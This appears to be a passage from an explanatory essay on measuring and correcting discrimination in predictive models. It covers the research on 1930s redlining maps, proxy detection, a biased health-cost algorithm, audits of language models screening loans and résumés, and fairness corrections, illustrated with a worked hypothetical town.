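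Bohren and colleagues estimated that the systemic part was roughly half of the total for a typical local market. It was smaller where there were very few openings, because hardly anyone could gain experience, and where there were very many, because nearly everyone could. This estimate is less secure than the callback rates. The fictitious applicants never held the jobs, so the estimate relies on managers' survey answers and a model of how people look for work.

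Their other experiment shows that a decomposition can also err in the opposite direction. They had a language model write recommendation letters for identical CVs with male and female names, and asked 296 hiring managers to rate the candidates. Managers offered men with letters written for men 21 percent more than women with letters written for women. The gap nearly disappeared when a woman's application came with a letter written for a man, with only the name and pronouns changed, so almost all of it came from the letters. But controlling for measures of the letters' language, such as words about leadership and ability, hardly reduced the gap. An ordinary decomposition would have classed it as unexplained and attributed it to the managers, because nobody had measured the right feature of the text.

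People who know about past discrimination may still not adjust for it. In an earlier version of the study, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers that black applicants had less experience partly because employers had discriminated against them. The managers still rated those applicants lower, almost entirely because of the difference in experience.

In *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"*, McMillon (2024) calls this definition of systemic discrimination precise but much narrower than those in other social sciences. If the town's banks refused mortgages to everyone in South, and B had settled there freely, nobody discriminated against B as a group, so it isn't clear that the definition covers the case. McMillon is more interested in why the effects of injustice last. In the simplest version of McMillon's model, only a fraction of each period's inequity carries over to the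 next. If half carried over each generation, a 6-point gap would be under 1 point after three generations. A gap that lasts much longer suggests that something is sustaining it, as when someone loses a job because of an unjust arrest.

### What the lending maps did

Experimenters can measure discrimination by sending out applications themselves. Measuring the effects of lenders' refusals in the 1930s is much harder, but the lender needs that evidence to know whether South would be risky if those refusals had not happened.

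The best-studied case is a set of maps by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a US federal agency. Between 1935 and 1940, HOLC graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities from A, the safest for lenders, to D, the riskiest, which it coloured red. Race openly affected the grades. According to the notes on one D area in Tacoma, the area might have earned a C without its black and foreign residents.

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, estimated what these grades did to neighbourhoods. They used maps of 149 cities and census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare strips a quarter of a mile wide on either side of each border between grades. Residents that close together share the same job market and public transport, but mapmakers often drew borders where neighbourhoods already differed. Along borders between C and D, the gap in the black share of residents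 had more than doubled between 1910 and 1930, before the maps existed.

To allow for this, the researchers laid a grid over each city and chose lines that HOLC had not used as borders. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides had been diverging before the maps in the same way as the two sides of the real borders. Differences across these comparison lines suggest what would have happened without a change of grade. By 1960 the racial gap across them was roughly zero, but the gap across the real borders kept growing. The estimated effect on the black share of residents peaked at 11.1 percentage points in 1970, with a standard error of 3.1, and was still 2 to 3 points between 1990 and 2010. Home ownership was 3 to 4 points lower on the D side until 1980 and 1 to 2 points lower after that, while there was almost no gap across the comparison lines.

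Aaronson and colleagues checked this in two other ways. First, they looked only at borders that the earlier data gave HOLC little reason to draw, perhaps because a mapmaker needed to close off a shape. There was no racial gap across these borders before the maps, but by 1970 there was one of 9.1 points. Second, because HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, they compared cities just below and just above that size. Home ownership rose from 46 percent in 1930 to 58 percent in 1980 in the 26 unmapped cities, and from 48 to 55 percent in the 27 mapped ones.

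The maps also affected places where almost no black people lived at the time. Along borders between areas graded B and C, home ownership was still 7 to 8 percentage points lower on the C side in 2010. The gap was about half that along the borders HOLC had little reason to draw. The families first harmed there were mostly white, like the 200 members of group A in South whom we would miss if we only compared groups.

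Aaronson and colleagues attribute 15 to 30 percent of the difference in home ownership between C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980 to the maps. By that estimate, most of the difference had other causes, some of which were also unjust.

Other researchers doubt that the maps did even this much. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, blame the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages. They find that the FHA was excluding such neighbourhoods before HOLC drew its maps and changed little afterwards. HOLC, by contrast, lent widely in them, including to black homeowners. *The HOLC Maps* presents evidence that the FHA did not base its own maps mainly on HOLC's. According to *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021), an NBER summary of related research, the maps locked in existing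 segregation rather than creating it.

Cragun and Barnett (2025), in *The Impact of 1930s Maps of Mortgage Risk on Modern Home Ownership*, compared individual city blocks in Birmingham, Alabama. In 2010, people in lower-graded blocks were less likely to own their homes than neighbours a few blocks away, but this was already true in 1940. Cragun and Barnett conclude that comparisons based on recent data severely overstate the maps' effect. This is a strong objection to simple comparisons across borders, but a weaker one to the work of Aaronson and colleagues, who chose their comparison lines to match differences that existed before the maps. The objection also rests on early data from one city.

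The evidence about the FHA is harder to rebut. In Chicago, where an FHA map survives, about 82 percent of the population lived in areas that had the same grade on both agencies' maps, so a study of HOLC's borders may partly measure what the FHA did. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their estimates combine the two effects wherever the borders coincide. Their comparison of cities just above and below 40,000 people is better evidence about HOLC, because the FHA presumably operated in both groups, but it covers only 53 small cities.

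Which agency was responsible matters little to a lender today. In the 1930s the FHA told valuers in its manuals to mark down areas with "undesirable racial or nationality groups", so the injustice isn't in doubt. But the size of its effect is uncertain, and even the best estimates cover home ownership and house prices, not defaults. To work out how much of a postcode's extra risk would disappear without redlining, the lender would also have to know how much the losses in home ownership and house prices raise the chance that a borrower there defaults.

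### Can race be a cause?

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject a basic assumption of these causal graphs. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department treats sex as separate from its social consequences, so that we could change sex and either let the consequences follow or hold them fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category partly consists of the roles, expectations and treatment that the graph lists as its effects. Once we remove those, it is unclear what we are supposed to be changing. The same argument applies to race. If being confined to South was part of what it meant to belong to B in this town, we can't straightforwardly ask how a member of B would have fared in A's situation while still belonging to B.

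One reply is that researchers don't need to change anybody's race, only what a decision-maker believes about it. Bohren and colleagues changed only the names on applications, and among applicants without experience, firms called back only about half as many with black names as with white ones. Zhang and colleagues describe a direct effect as what would happen if a bank were told that its applicants came from the other group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that a name also suggests a neighbourhood, a class background and much else, so the experiment doesn't isolate race. That seems right, but it doesn't make the gap in callbacks less troubling, because an applicant can object to it without a theory of what race is.

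This reply works less well for indirect effects. Nobody can change what the town's officials believed about B's ancestors and then observe where the ancestors' descendants live. Bohren and colleagues' network helps a little, because it breaks a long history into separate decisions, each made by someone with beliefs about the people they were judging. But researchers can rarely run an experiment on more than one or two of those decisions.

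For indirect effects, it is more promising to treat the injustice, rather than the group, as the cause. Aaronson and colleagues compared neighbourhoods that got different grades. An official could easily have written down a different grade, so the comparison didn't require imagining black residents as white. Similarly, Di Bello and colleagues' test removes an unjust mechanism and leaves people's race unchanged. In the town, we can suppose that the council never passed its ban, and we don't have to decide what B would be if it were A.

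The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to name each injustice in advance. A graph that starts from group membership picks up every difference between A and B, including those that nobody can trace to a particular act, while a study of the ban picks up only the ban's effects. If employers also turned away members of B for decades and kept no records of it, the effect of those refusals on savings would look like an ordinary fact about the borrowers.

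## Finding proxies and wrong targets in a working model

An auditor who can't determine what effects the maps of the 1930s had can still test a predictor in use today. The auditor can check whether it infers people's group from other features and whether it predicts what its owner wants to know.

### Proxies, alone and in pairs

A feature that reveals a person's group has no effect if the predictor ignores it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, therefore look for two properties together. A calculation inside the predictor counts as a proxy if its result is strongly associated with a protected group and if changing that result would change the decision. They measure the association like this:

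association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

Here X is the result of the calculation, Z is the group, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once we know Z, H(Z | X) is the uncertainty that remains about Z once we know X, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if we can work out either one exactly from the other, and 0 if knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. In the larger town, someone guessing a borrower's group from their district would be right eight times in ten, but the association is only 0.16.

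To measure influence, the auditor replaces a borrower's result with that of another borrower chosen at random, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how often the decision changes. If the lender refuses everyone in South, the decision changes half the time, because half the borrowers live in each district. The auditor has to decide how much association and how much influence are too much.

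A test for proxies has to require an association in both directions. Enough features together nearly always identify a person's group, so a one-way test would rule out most predictors. If a bank uses zip codes only to identify suburbs, and the suburbs have the same racial mix as the rest of the city, the bank's calculation doesn't reveal race, even though a zip code may.

Comparing approval rates can also miss a proxy. In one example, a bank uses zip codes to favour white applicants, then hides this by offering loans to people who show little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. This removes the association between race and loan offers, but the bank still uses zip code as a proxy for race.

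Sometimes two features together act as a proxy when neither does alone. Suppose the larger town once ran separate schools, with group A in a building called Park and group B in one called Hill, and swapped the buildings in 1990. Half the borrowers in each group went to school before the swap and half after it.

| | Went to Hill | Went to Park |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 500 members of B | 500 members of A |
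| After 1990 | 500 members of A | 500 members of B |

Half of each school's former pupils belong to A and half to B, so school has no association with group. Age has none either, but school and age together identify everybody's group. If B's schools had less money and their pupils now default more often, a predictor could learn to combine the two features, and an auditor who checked features one at a time would miss this proxy.

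Datta and colleagues' program can find pairs like this because it tests the calculations inside the predictor as well as its input features. It needs the predictor's code and the group of each person in the test data, but not the causal graph that estimating path-specific effects requires. It can miss a proxy spread over many calculations that each have little influence. A person must judge whether each proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues note that US law did not then treat a voluntary trait such as hairstyle as a proxy for race, however strong the correlation.

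### A health score that predicted costs

A predictor can also mislead because the recorded outcome it predicts is a poor substitute for the target. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied a commercial algorithm that a US hospital system used to choose patients for a programme for complex health needs. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

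The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. They could therefore check whether patients with equal scores had equal costs and were equally ill.

| Patients with equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
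|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the score for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, costs were about equal, so the score was well calibrated for cost, but Black patients were considerably sicker. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia, so the gap in health didn't depend on how the researchers counted conditions.

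This happened because Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on other research to explain this. Poorer patients have more trouble getting transport or time off work, even when they have insurance. A trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors found that those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

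The researchers then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, again without race, changing only the outcome being predicted. "Avoidable costs" here means costs from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the new predictor estimated | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
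| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also identified more of the illness but less of the cost. Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

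In a simulation, the study's researchers swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. None of the new predictors brought the share close to that level.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 the maker and the researchers hoped to include such improvements in a later version. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, credits the team with a fairer and more accurate algorithm, but cautions that the original findings concern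 one algorithm at one medical centre. That caution seems to matter more for the figures on who entered the programme than for the basic finding, which the maker reproduced nationally.

The case is hard to classify as either faulty records or unjust facts. The cost records were correct, and the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. Costs were lower for Black patients because access to care was unequal, which is unjust. The error arose when the hospital treated a good estimate of spending as an estimate of illness. An insurer could have used the same score to plan its budget without error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* denies that this was "model bias in the conventional sense", and argues that the cost measure would have passed a conventional check. It was still model bias in the wider sense that includes the choice of target, and the sicker patients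 lost out under either definition.

Changing the target didn't give anyone better access to care. Measuring illness correctly helped Black patients because a high score brought them extra treatment. For a lender, measuring risk correctly has the opposite effect, since a high score leads to a refusal. The new target may also still miss some of Black patients' illness. A condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9.

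### Files that contain only approved loans

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, show that a predictor trained on a prejudiced lender's files can favor the group the lender was prejudiced against instead of copying the prejudice.

Suppose 100 members of A and 100 members of B apply for loans in South. In each group, the 50 applicants with strong references would default 10 percent of the time, and the 50 with weak references would default 30 percent of the time. The loan officers read the references but don't record them. They approve everyone from A but, out of prejudice, only the 50 members of B with strong references.

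| What the lender does with the files | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts default from approved loans | 20% | 10% |
| Predicts whether the officers would refuse | 0% | 50% |
| Counts refused applicants as defaulters | 20% | 55% |

The true default rate is 20 percent in both groups. A predictor trained on approved loans, with the applicant's group as an input, will estimate group B's default rate at 10 percent, because the loan officers rejected everyone in B who was likely to default.

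This reversal happens only if the lender knows outcomes just for approved applicants, the officers hold B to a stricter standard, and they use information that isn't in the files. If they had refused half of B at random, the approved half would have defaulted 20 percent of the time and the predictor would have scored both groups correctly. The predictor reproduces the officers' prejudice in full if the lender trains it to imitate them, as developers of hiring software often do, or assumes that everyone they refused would have defaulted.

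Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. In the larger town, staff wrongly marked some late payments by members of B as defaults. A lender with both selective approvals and mislabelled payments can't tell from its files which has the larger effect. Selective approval can also work against a group that officers once favoured. If they had approved everyone from B but only A's 50 applicants with strong references, the predictor would put the risk of default at 20 percent for B and 10 percent for A, although both groups have the same true risk.

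### When an extra feature makes a predictor worse

Developers commonly give a predictor all the information they have, assuming that useless features will do no harm. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows why this can fail when the recorded outcome is biased.

With the lender's uncorrected files, a predictor that uses only district gives everyone in South a score of 24 percent, 4 points above the true rate. If the lender adds group as a feature, the 200 members of A there get the correct 20 percent, but the 800 members of B get 25. The new predictor matches the files better, but the average squared error in South, measured against the true rates, rises from 16 to 20.

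The problem can be stronger with arrest data. Suppose police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another, and one man from each has two past arrests. The first man, from the heavily policed neighbourhood, has then probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. If each man's behaviour moves halfway towards an average of six offences next year, the first will commit five and the second seven. Police will then arrest the first about 2.5 times and the second about 1.75 times. For men with the same number of past arrests, living in the heavily policed neighbourhood therefore predicts more arrests but fewer offences.

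Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a condition for leaving a feature out. It applies when the feature's correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike in the other features. If the estimate also changes linearly with the feature, leaving the feature out makes the predictor at least as accurate about the true outcome. The lender's example shows that a feature can also do harm when its correlation with the true outcome is zero.

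An auditor can calculate the correlation with arrests, but not with crimes. When the researchers tested the idea on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, they had to simulate who later committed offences, under a range of assumptions about neighbourhood and crime. Checking the predictions against later arrests would not have helped, because that test favours the predictor that better predicts where the police will be. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, likewise conclude that correcting biased data in general requires people to know how the bias arose or judge what unbiased data would look like.

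### Language models as loan officers and recruiters

These older tests suit predictors with a known formula and a recorded outcome. Some lenders and employers now use language models, programs that learn mainly from huge amounts of text, to help screen applicants. Tracing every calculation in one is impractical, so auditors usually change one detail of an application and see whether the model's answer changes.

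In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that US lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small, openly available language models evaluated each application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. The researchers also repeated the test with instructions meant to prevent discrimination.

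The table gives the average number of percentage points by which denials were more common for the minority neighbourhood.

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

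The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of applications, compared with 34.0 percent of the same applications with a White neighbourhood. Mistral-7B hardly changed its decisions, but it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for a denial in those Hispanic neighbourhoods instead of 2.6, a difference that an audit of decisions alone would have missed.

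The audit can't directly show whether the models picked up a real link between neighbourhood and default or only associations in text, because lenders had denied all the applications and nobody knows who would have repaid. Some of the reasons the models gave suggest associations in text. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history. The models' reasons also matched the actual lenders' reasons poorly, and for three of the models the match was slightly worse when the application showed its real neighbourhood.

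The gaps may be a different size in real lending. The applications did not include credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. Agarwal and colleagues also used much smaller models than lenders are likely to choose, and most of these models had not been trained on the text format they were given.

Audits of hiring give better evidence that such associations need not follow real outcomes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant gap or advanced Black names more often, by up to 3.01 points. The relative performance of Black and White workers is unlikely to have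 reversed in about a year. A change in how developers train the models is a more plausible explanation, and Gao and colleagues suggest the same.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model with that 3.01-point gap in favour of Black names, also had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage audit. So an auditor can't assume that a model which favours a group in one task will favour it in another. The wording of a job advert can also affect which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them.

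Other answers may reflect the world more closely. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The estimates averaged 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. If employers pay men more for the same work, the estimates could be reasonably accurate forecasts of what they would offer, but an employer that used them to set salaries would help make them true. Part of the gap came from the adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

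An auditor needs outcomes, such as repayments or job performance, to find out whether an association is real, but they won't show whether it began with an injustice. Suppose the lender in the larger town has corrected its files and submits to all these tests in two versions of the example, one where floods cause the extra defaults in South and one where refused mortgages do. In both, district has an association of 0.16 with group and an influence of 0.5 on decisions. Default is the right target, the records are correct, and changing an applicant's address from South to North lowers the score by 10 points. The auditor would have to look at the river and the banks' old files to tell the two versions apart.

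## Changing the predictor

Suppose the lender in the larger town wants to stop the old ban from raising group B's scores. Its files are now correct. Borrowers default 10 percent of the time in North and 20 percent in South, so the average score is 12 percent for A and 18 percent for B. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several ways to change such a predictor. We can compare the scores each method produces with the town's true default rates, which a real lender never knows exactly.

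### Leaving out the feature

Insurers have been subject to this remedy for well over a century. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, call it the classical solution when a rating factor reinforces discrimination. In 1884 Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge black customers different premiums. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, with support from the insurer Prudential, published a book on the higher mortality of black Americans and argued that insurers could comply only by not insuring them at all. In the 20th century, when the law forbade insurers and lenders to use race, some turned to redlining instead.

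District is the only feature the town's lender has, so deleting it gives everyone a score of 15 percent, the overall default rate. That overstates A's average risk by 3 points and understates B's by 3. The gap between the groups has gone, but the errors for individuals are larger. Scores are 5 points too low for everyone in South and 5 points too high for everyone in North, including the 200 members of B who live there and were better off before the change.

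With more features, the lender would have to delete every one that correlates with group. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, consider this nearly impossible in US criminal justice, because every tool they reviewed uses criminal history, which correlates with race. Deleting a feature also discards any information about risk that it carries independently of race.

Developers delete some features and keep others. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race predicted reoffending, but left it out of its risk assessment because race was "standing in" for things like economic deprivation and poor schools. The commission acknowledged that omitting race made the assessment somewhat less predictive. Yet it kept employment and marital status until 2012, and those features probably stood in for some of the same deprivation.

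### Averaging the group out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep a contentious feature while removing its use as a proxy. It has two steps:

1. Train the predictor with group as one of the features. Anything that group predicts by itself then counts towards group, and not towards a feature that happens to correlate with it.
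2. When scoring applicants, ignore their own group and enter the population average for everybody.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with invented data on defendants who fail to appear in court. A criminal record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk, and being Black adds 33.0. Half the population is Black, so the second step adds half of the 33.0 points to everyone's score. Two defendants' scores then differ only if one has a record and the other doesn't.

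Actuaries have a more general version, "discrimination-free" pricing. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, start with a predictor that doesn't use group, and show that its score is a weighted average:

blind score for x = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

Here x stands for the applicant's features, d for a group, and μ(x, d) for the best estimate for someone with those features in that group. The weight P(d | x) is the group's share among people with the same features. So the blind predictor is in effect guessing the applicant's group. The discrimination-free score replaces this guess with fixed weights:

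discrimination-free score for x = Σ μ(x, d) × P*(d)

The weights P*(d) are the same for every applicant. They are usually the groups' shares of all customers, though *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also allows other weights that society considers justified. In the town, the usual weights are one half for each group. The table shows the results of both formulas for three versions of the town.

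| What determines default | Blind score, North / South | Group averaged out, North / South |
|---|---|---|
| District only: 10% in North, 20% in South | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% |
| Group only: 10% for A, 20% for B | 12% / 18% | 15% / 15% |
| District only, but with 40 false defaults in B's files | 10% / 24% | 10% / 22.5% |

In the second row, an address has no effect on anyone's chance of default. The blind predictor assigns South a risk of 18 percent only because 80 percent of its borrowers belong to B (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18). Averaging removes this effect of group completely. In the first row, the actual town, averaging changes nothing, and the gap of 6 points between A and B remains. Group adds no information there once the lender knows the district, so the prediction contains no guess about group that averaging could remove.

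Removing a proxy effect is therefore not the same as removing a historical one. The ban moved members of B to a place where people actually default more often, and the method treats the higher default rate as a property of the place.

Lindholm and colleagues would regard the first row as free of discrimination. They consider a price uncontroversial if group has no influence on claims once the insurer knows the other features, whatever the reason group and those features are correlated. They also object to forcing average prices to be equal across groups. Suppose two insurers sell the same product, one to customers whose groups differ in some feature and the other to customers whose groups don't. If average prices had to be equal, only the second insurer could use the feature. This is a good objection when the difference arises by chance from which customers buy from which insurer, as they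 assume in their example. It is weaker in the town, because the council created the difference by force and every lender there faces it.

In the third row, averaging reduces the error that faulty records cause in South's score from 4 points to 2.5. A second method from Yang and Dobbie would remove the error. They train the predictor on white people only and apply it to everyone, because the records of white defendants may be less distorted. If the lender trained on A's files alone, it would get 10 and 20 percent, the true rates. The method assumes that A's records are right and that district affects both groups equally. It also uses only 200 borrowers in South instead of 1,000, so a real estimate would be less precise.

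Using New York court records, Yang and Dobbie report that both methods would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. This suggests that the proxy effects in such tools are large. We can't infer from this result how much of the remaining gap is historical, since neither method addresses that part.

The choice of weights can also have odd results. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes weights that vary with a customer's risk. In its example, men cost more to insure than women, and the riskiest customers of either sex get a price above the best estimate for men.

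### Imagining the ban away

A path-specific correction changes only the part of a score that comes through a causal path the lender considers unjust. Suppose that South has a higher default rate because it floods, which is bad luck, and that the ban is why so many members of B live there. The lender then keeps the effect of district on default but scores members of B as if they lived in the districts where they would have lived without the ban.

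The ban accounts for about 600 of the 800 members of B in South, but the lender can't tell which 600, so it treats each of the 800 as having a three-quarters chance of a North address:

score for B in South = 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 percent

Members of B in North keep their score of 10 percent, and B's average score falls to 12 percent, the same as A's. But B's true default rate stays at 18 percent, because the river still floods the people who live beside it. The lender expects 120 defaults from B and gets 180. With a limit of 15 percent, it now approves a member of B in South and refuses a neighbour from A who is just as likely to default.

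The figure of 12.5 percent depends on several assumptions:

- Without the ban, B would have lived where A does now. If the town had instead built no more houses in North and each group had split evenly between the districts, only 300 of B's 800 members in South would have lived in North. Their score would be 16.25 percent, and the lender would still refuse them. A's score in North would rise to 13.75 percent, because some of its members would have lived in South.
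- Everyone from B who lives in North today would have lived there anyway. If people's present addresses told us nothing about where they would have lived, every member of B would get 12 percent.
- District itself causes the difference in default. Someone who would have taken their risk with them to North gains nothing from an imaginary move.
- North would have stayed as safe, and South as risky, after 600 people changed places.

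The first of these determines whether 800 people get a loan, and it is a guess about housing construction that didn't happen. If the lender had blamed refused mortgages instead of floods, it would have corrected the other link, from district to default. Everyone in town would then get a prediction of 10 percent, including the 200 members of A in South, although 15 percent of borrowers would still default.

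Zhang and colleagues apply this kind of correction to the training data. Their program changes the probability of the outcome for each combination of features until the effects along the unacceptable routes fall below 5 points, while altering the data as little as possible. It then generates a new dataset that anyone can use to train a predictor. Where one variable lies on both an acceptable and an unacceptable route, so that nobody can measure their effects separately, the program cuts the links that carry the unacceptable effect.

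Kilbertus and colleagues correct the predictor itself. Suppose that in another version of the town, living in South reduces a household's savings by $3,000, and each missing $1,000 adds 2 points to the score. A predictor that uses only savings then adds 6 points to the average score in South. The procedure adds district to the predictor with a weight of minus 6 points, which exactly cancels the effect of district on the score through savings. People in South with more savings than their neighbours still get better scores. A lender that had deleted district as a precaution couldn't make this correction, because it would need to know which applicants live in South.

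A broader standard is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A predictor meets it if each person's score would be the same if they had belonged to the other group and everything that group membership affects had changed too. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes it as requiring that neither the protected attribute nor its proxies influence the decision. A score based on district fails, because someone from B who lives in South would probably have lived in North if they had belonged to A. The simplest way to pass is to use only facts that group membership doesn't affect. The lender has no such facts, so this would mean giving everyone 15 percent again.

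In its basic form, counterfactual fairness rules out any effect of group on score, whether it arose justly or unjustly. If B's ancestors had settled by the river because they liked fishing, a score based on district would fail in the same way. A group-blind score based on district could pass in a town where banks had refused mortgages to everyone in South but the two groups lived in the same places. The standard protects people from the effects of their group membership, so it protects them from the effects of past injustice only when that injustice was aimed at the group.

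### Repairing the files

Data repair also starts with the training data, but doesn't need a causal graph. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues proposed removing each person's protected group from the data, then altering the other features until nobody could predict group membership from them. For a feature like income, this can mean assigning the same income to the people at the median of each group, and doing the same at every other rank.

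District has only two values, so the lender would have to change some addresses at random. It could relabel 300 members of A from North to South, and 300 members of B from South to North. Each group would then have 500 people under each label. Of the 1,000 people labelled North, 130 default, and of the 1,000 labelled South, 170 do. A predictor trained on these files gives scores of 13 percent for North and 17 percent for South, so both groups average 15 percent.

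This works only if the lender also alters the addresses of new applicants. If it repairs the old files but uses new applicants' real addresses, A averages 13.8 percent and B 16.2, so 2.4 points of the gap return.

Something like this may have happened when Zhang and colleagues tested data repair. In their US training data, repair reduced the effect of sex on income through marital status from 17.5 points to 5.0, but the effect was 16.7 or 16.8 points in the predictions, depending on the type of predictor. Their own method left 4.9 points in the training data and about 4 in the predictions. They conclude that repairing data doesn't guarantee fair predictions. However, they seem to have repaired only the training files and not the test files, which is a harsh test of a method that changes the features. The two methods were similarly accurate, at about 81.4 percent for repair and 80.5 percent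 for theirs. Repair distorted the data much more, because it removed every connection between sex and the other features, including those that Zhang and colleagues considered acceptable.

A lender could also leave its files as they are and give more weight to recent ones. Suppose banks have started lending in South and its default rate has fallen from 20 to 14 percent. The lender has 800 old loans from South, with 160 defaults, and 200 recent ones, with 28. Counting all loans equally gives a score of 18.8 percent. Counting each recent loan four times gives 17 percent, and using only the recent ones gives 14. Using only the recent loans removes the outdated data but makes the estimate less certain, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

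Reweighting like this helps only to the extent that conditions have changed. If families in South still lack savings because of what happened to their grandparents, the newest loans will have the same default rate as the oldest. And if the lender has been refusing everyone in South, it has no recent loans there to count.

### When a fairness constraint restores accuracy

All the corrections so far that closed the gap made the scores less accurate. When the records are wrong, a constraint can make the scores more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove this for a rule called equal opportunity, which requires a predictor to approve the same share of good candidates from each group. In lending, the good candidates are the people who would repay.

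Suppose 300 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. In both groups, half have good references. People with good references repay 80 percent of the time and the rest repay 20 percent of the time, so the most accurate rule is to approve those with good references. But staff have recorded half of group B's repayments as defaults.

| | Good references: repaid / defaulted | Poor references: repaid / defaulted |
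|---|---|---|
| A, in fact and in the files | 120 / 30 | 30 / 120 |
| B, in fact | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 |
| B, in the files | 20 / 30 | 5 / 45 |

According to the files, even members of B with good references default more often than not. A predictor trained to match the files will therefore refuse everyone in B, including the 50 out of 100 who would have repaid.

With the constraint added, the lender returns to the right rule, which is to approve everyone with good references. That rule approves 120 of A's 150 recorded repayers and 20 of B's 25, or 80 percent of each. It satisfies the constraint even in the faulty files because staff were equally likely to mislabel a repayment whatever the person's references. Refusing all of B would satisfy the constraint only if the lender also refused all of A, and refusing everyone would contradict 175 of the recorded outcomes, compared with 95 for the right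 rule. The lender's true errors about B therefore fall from 50 to 20.

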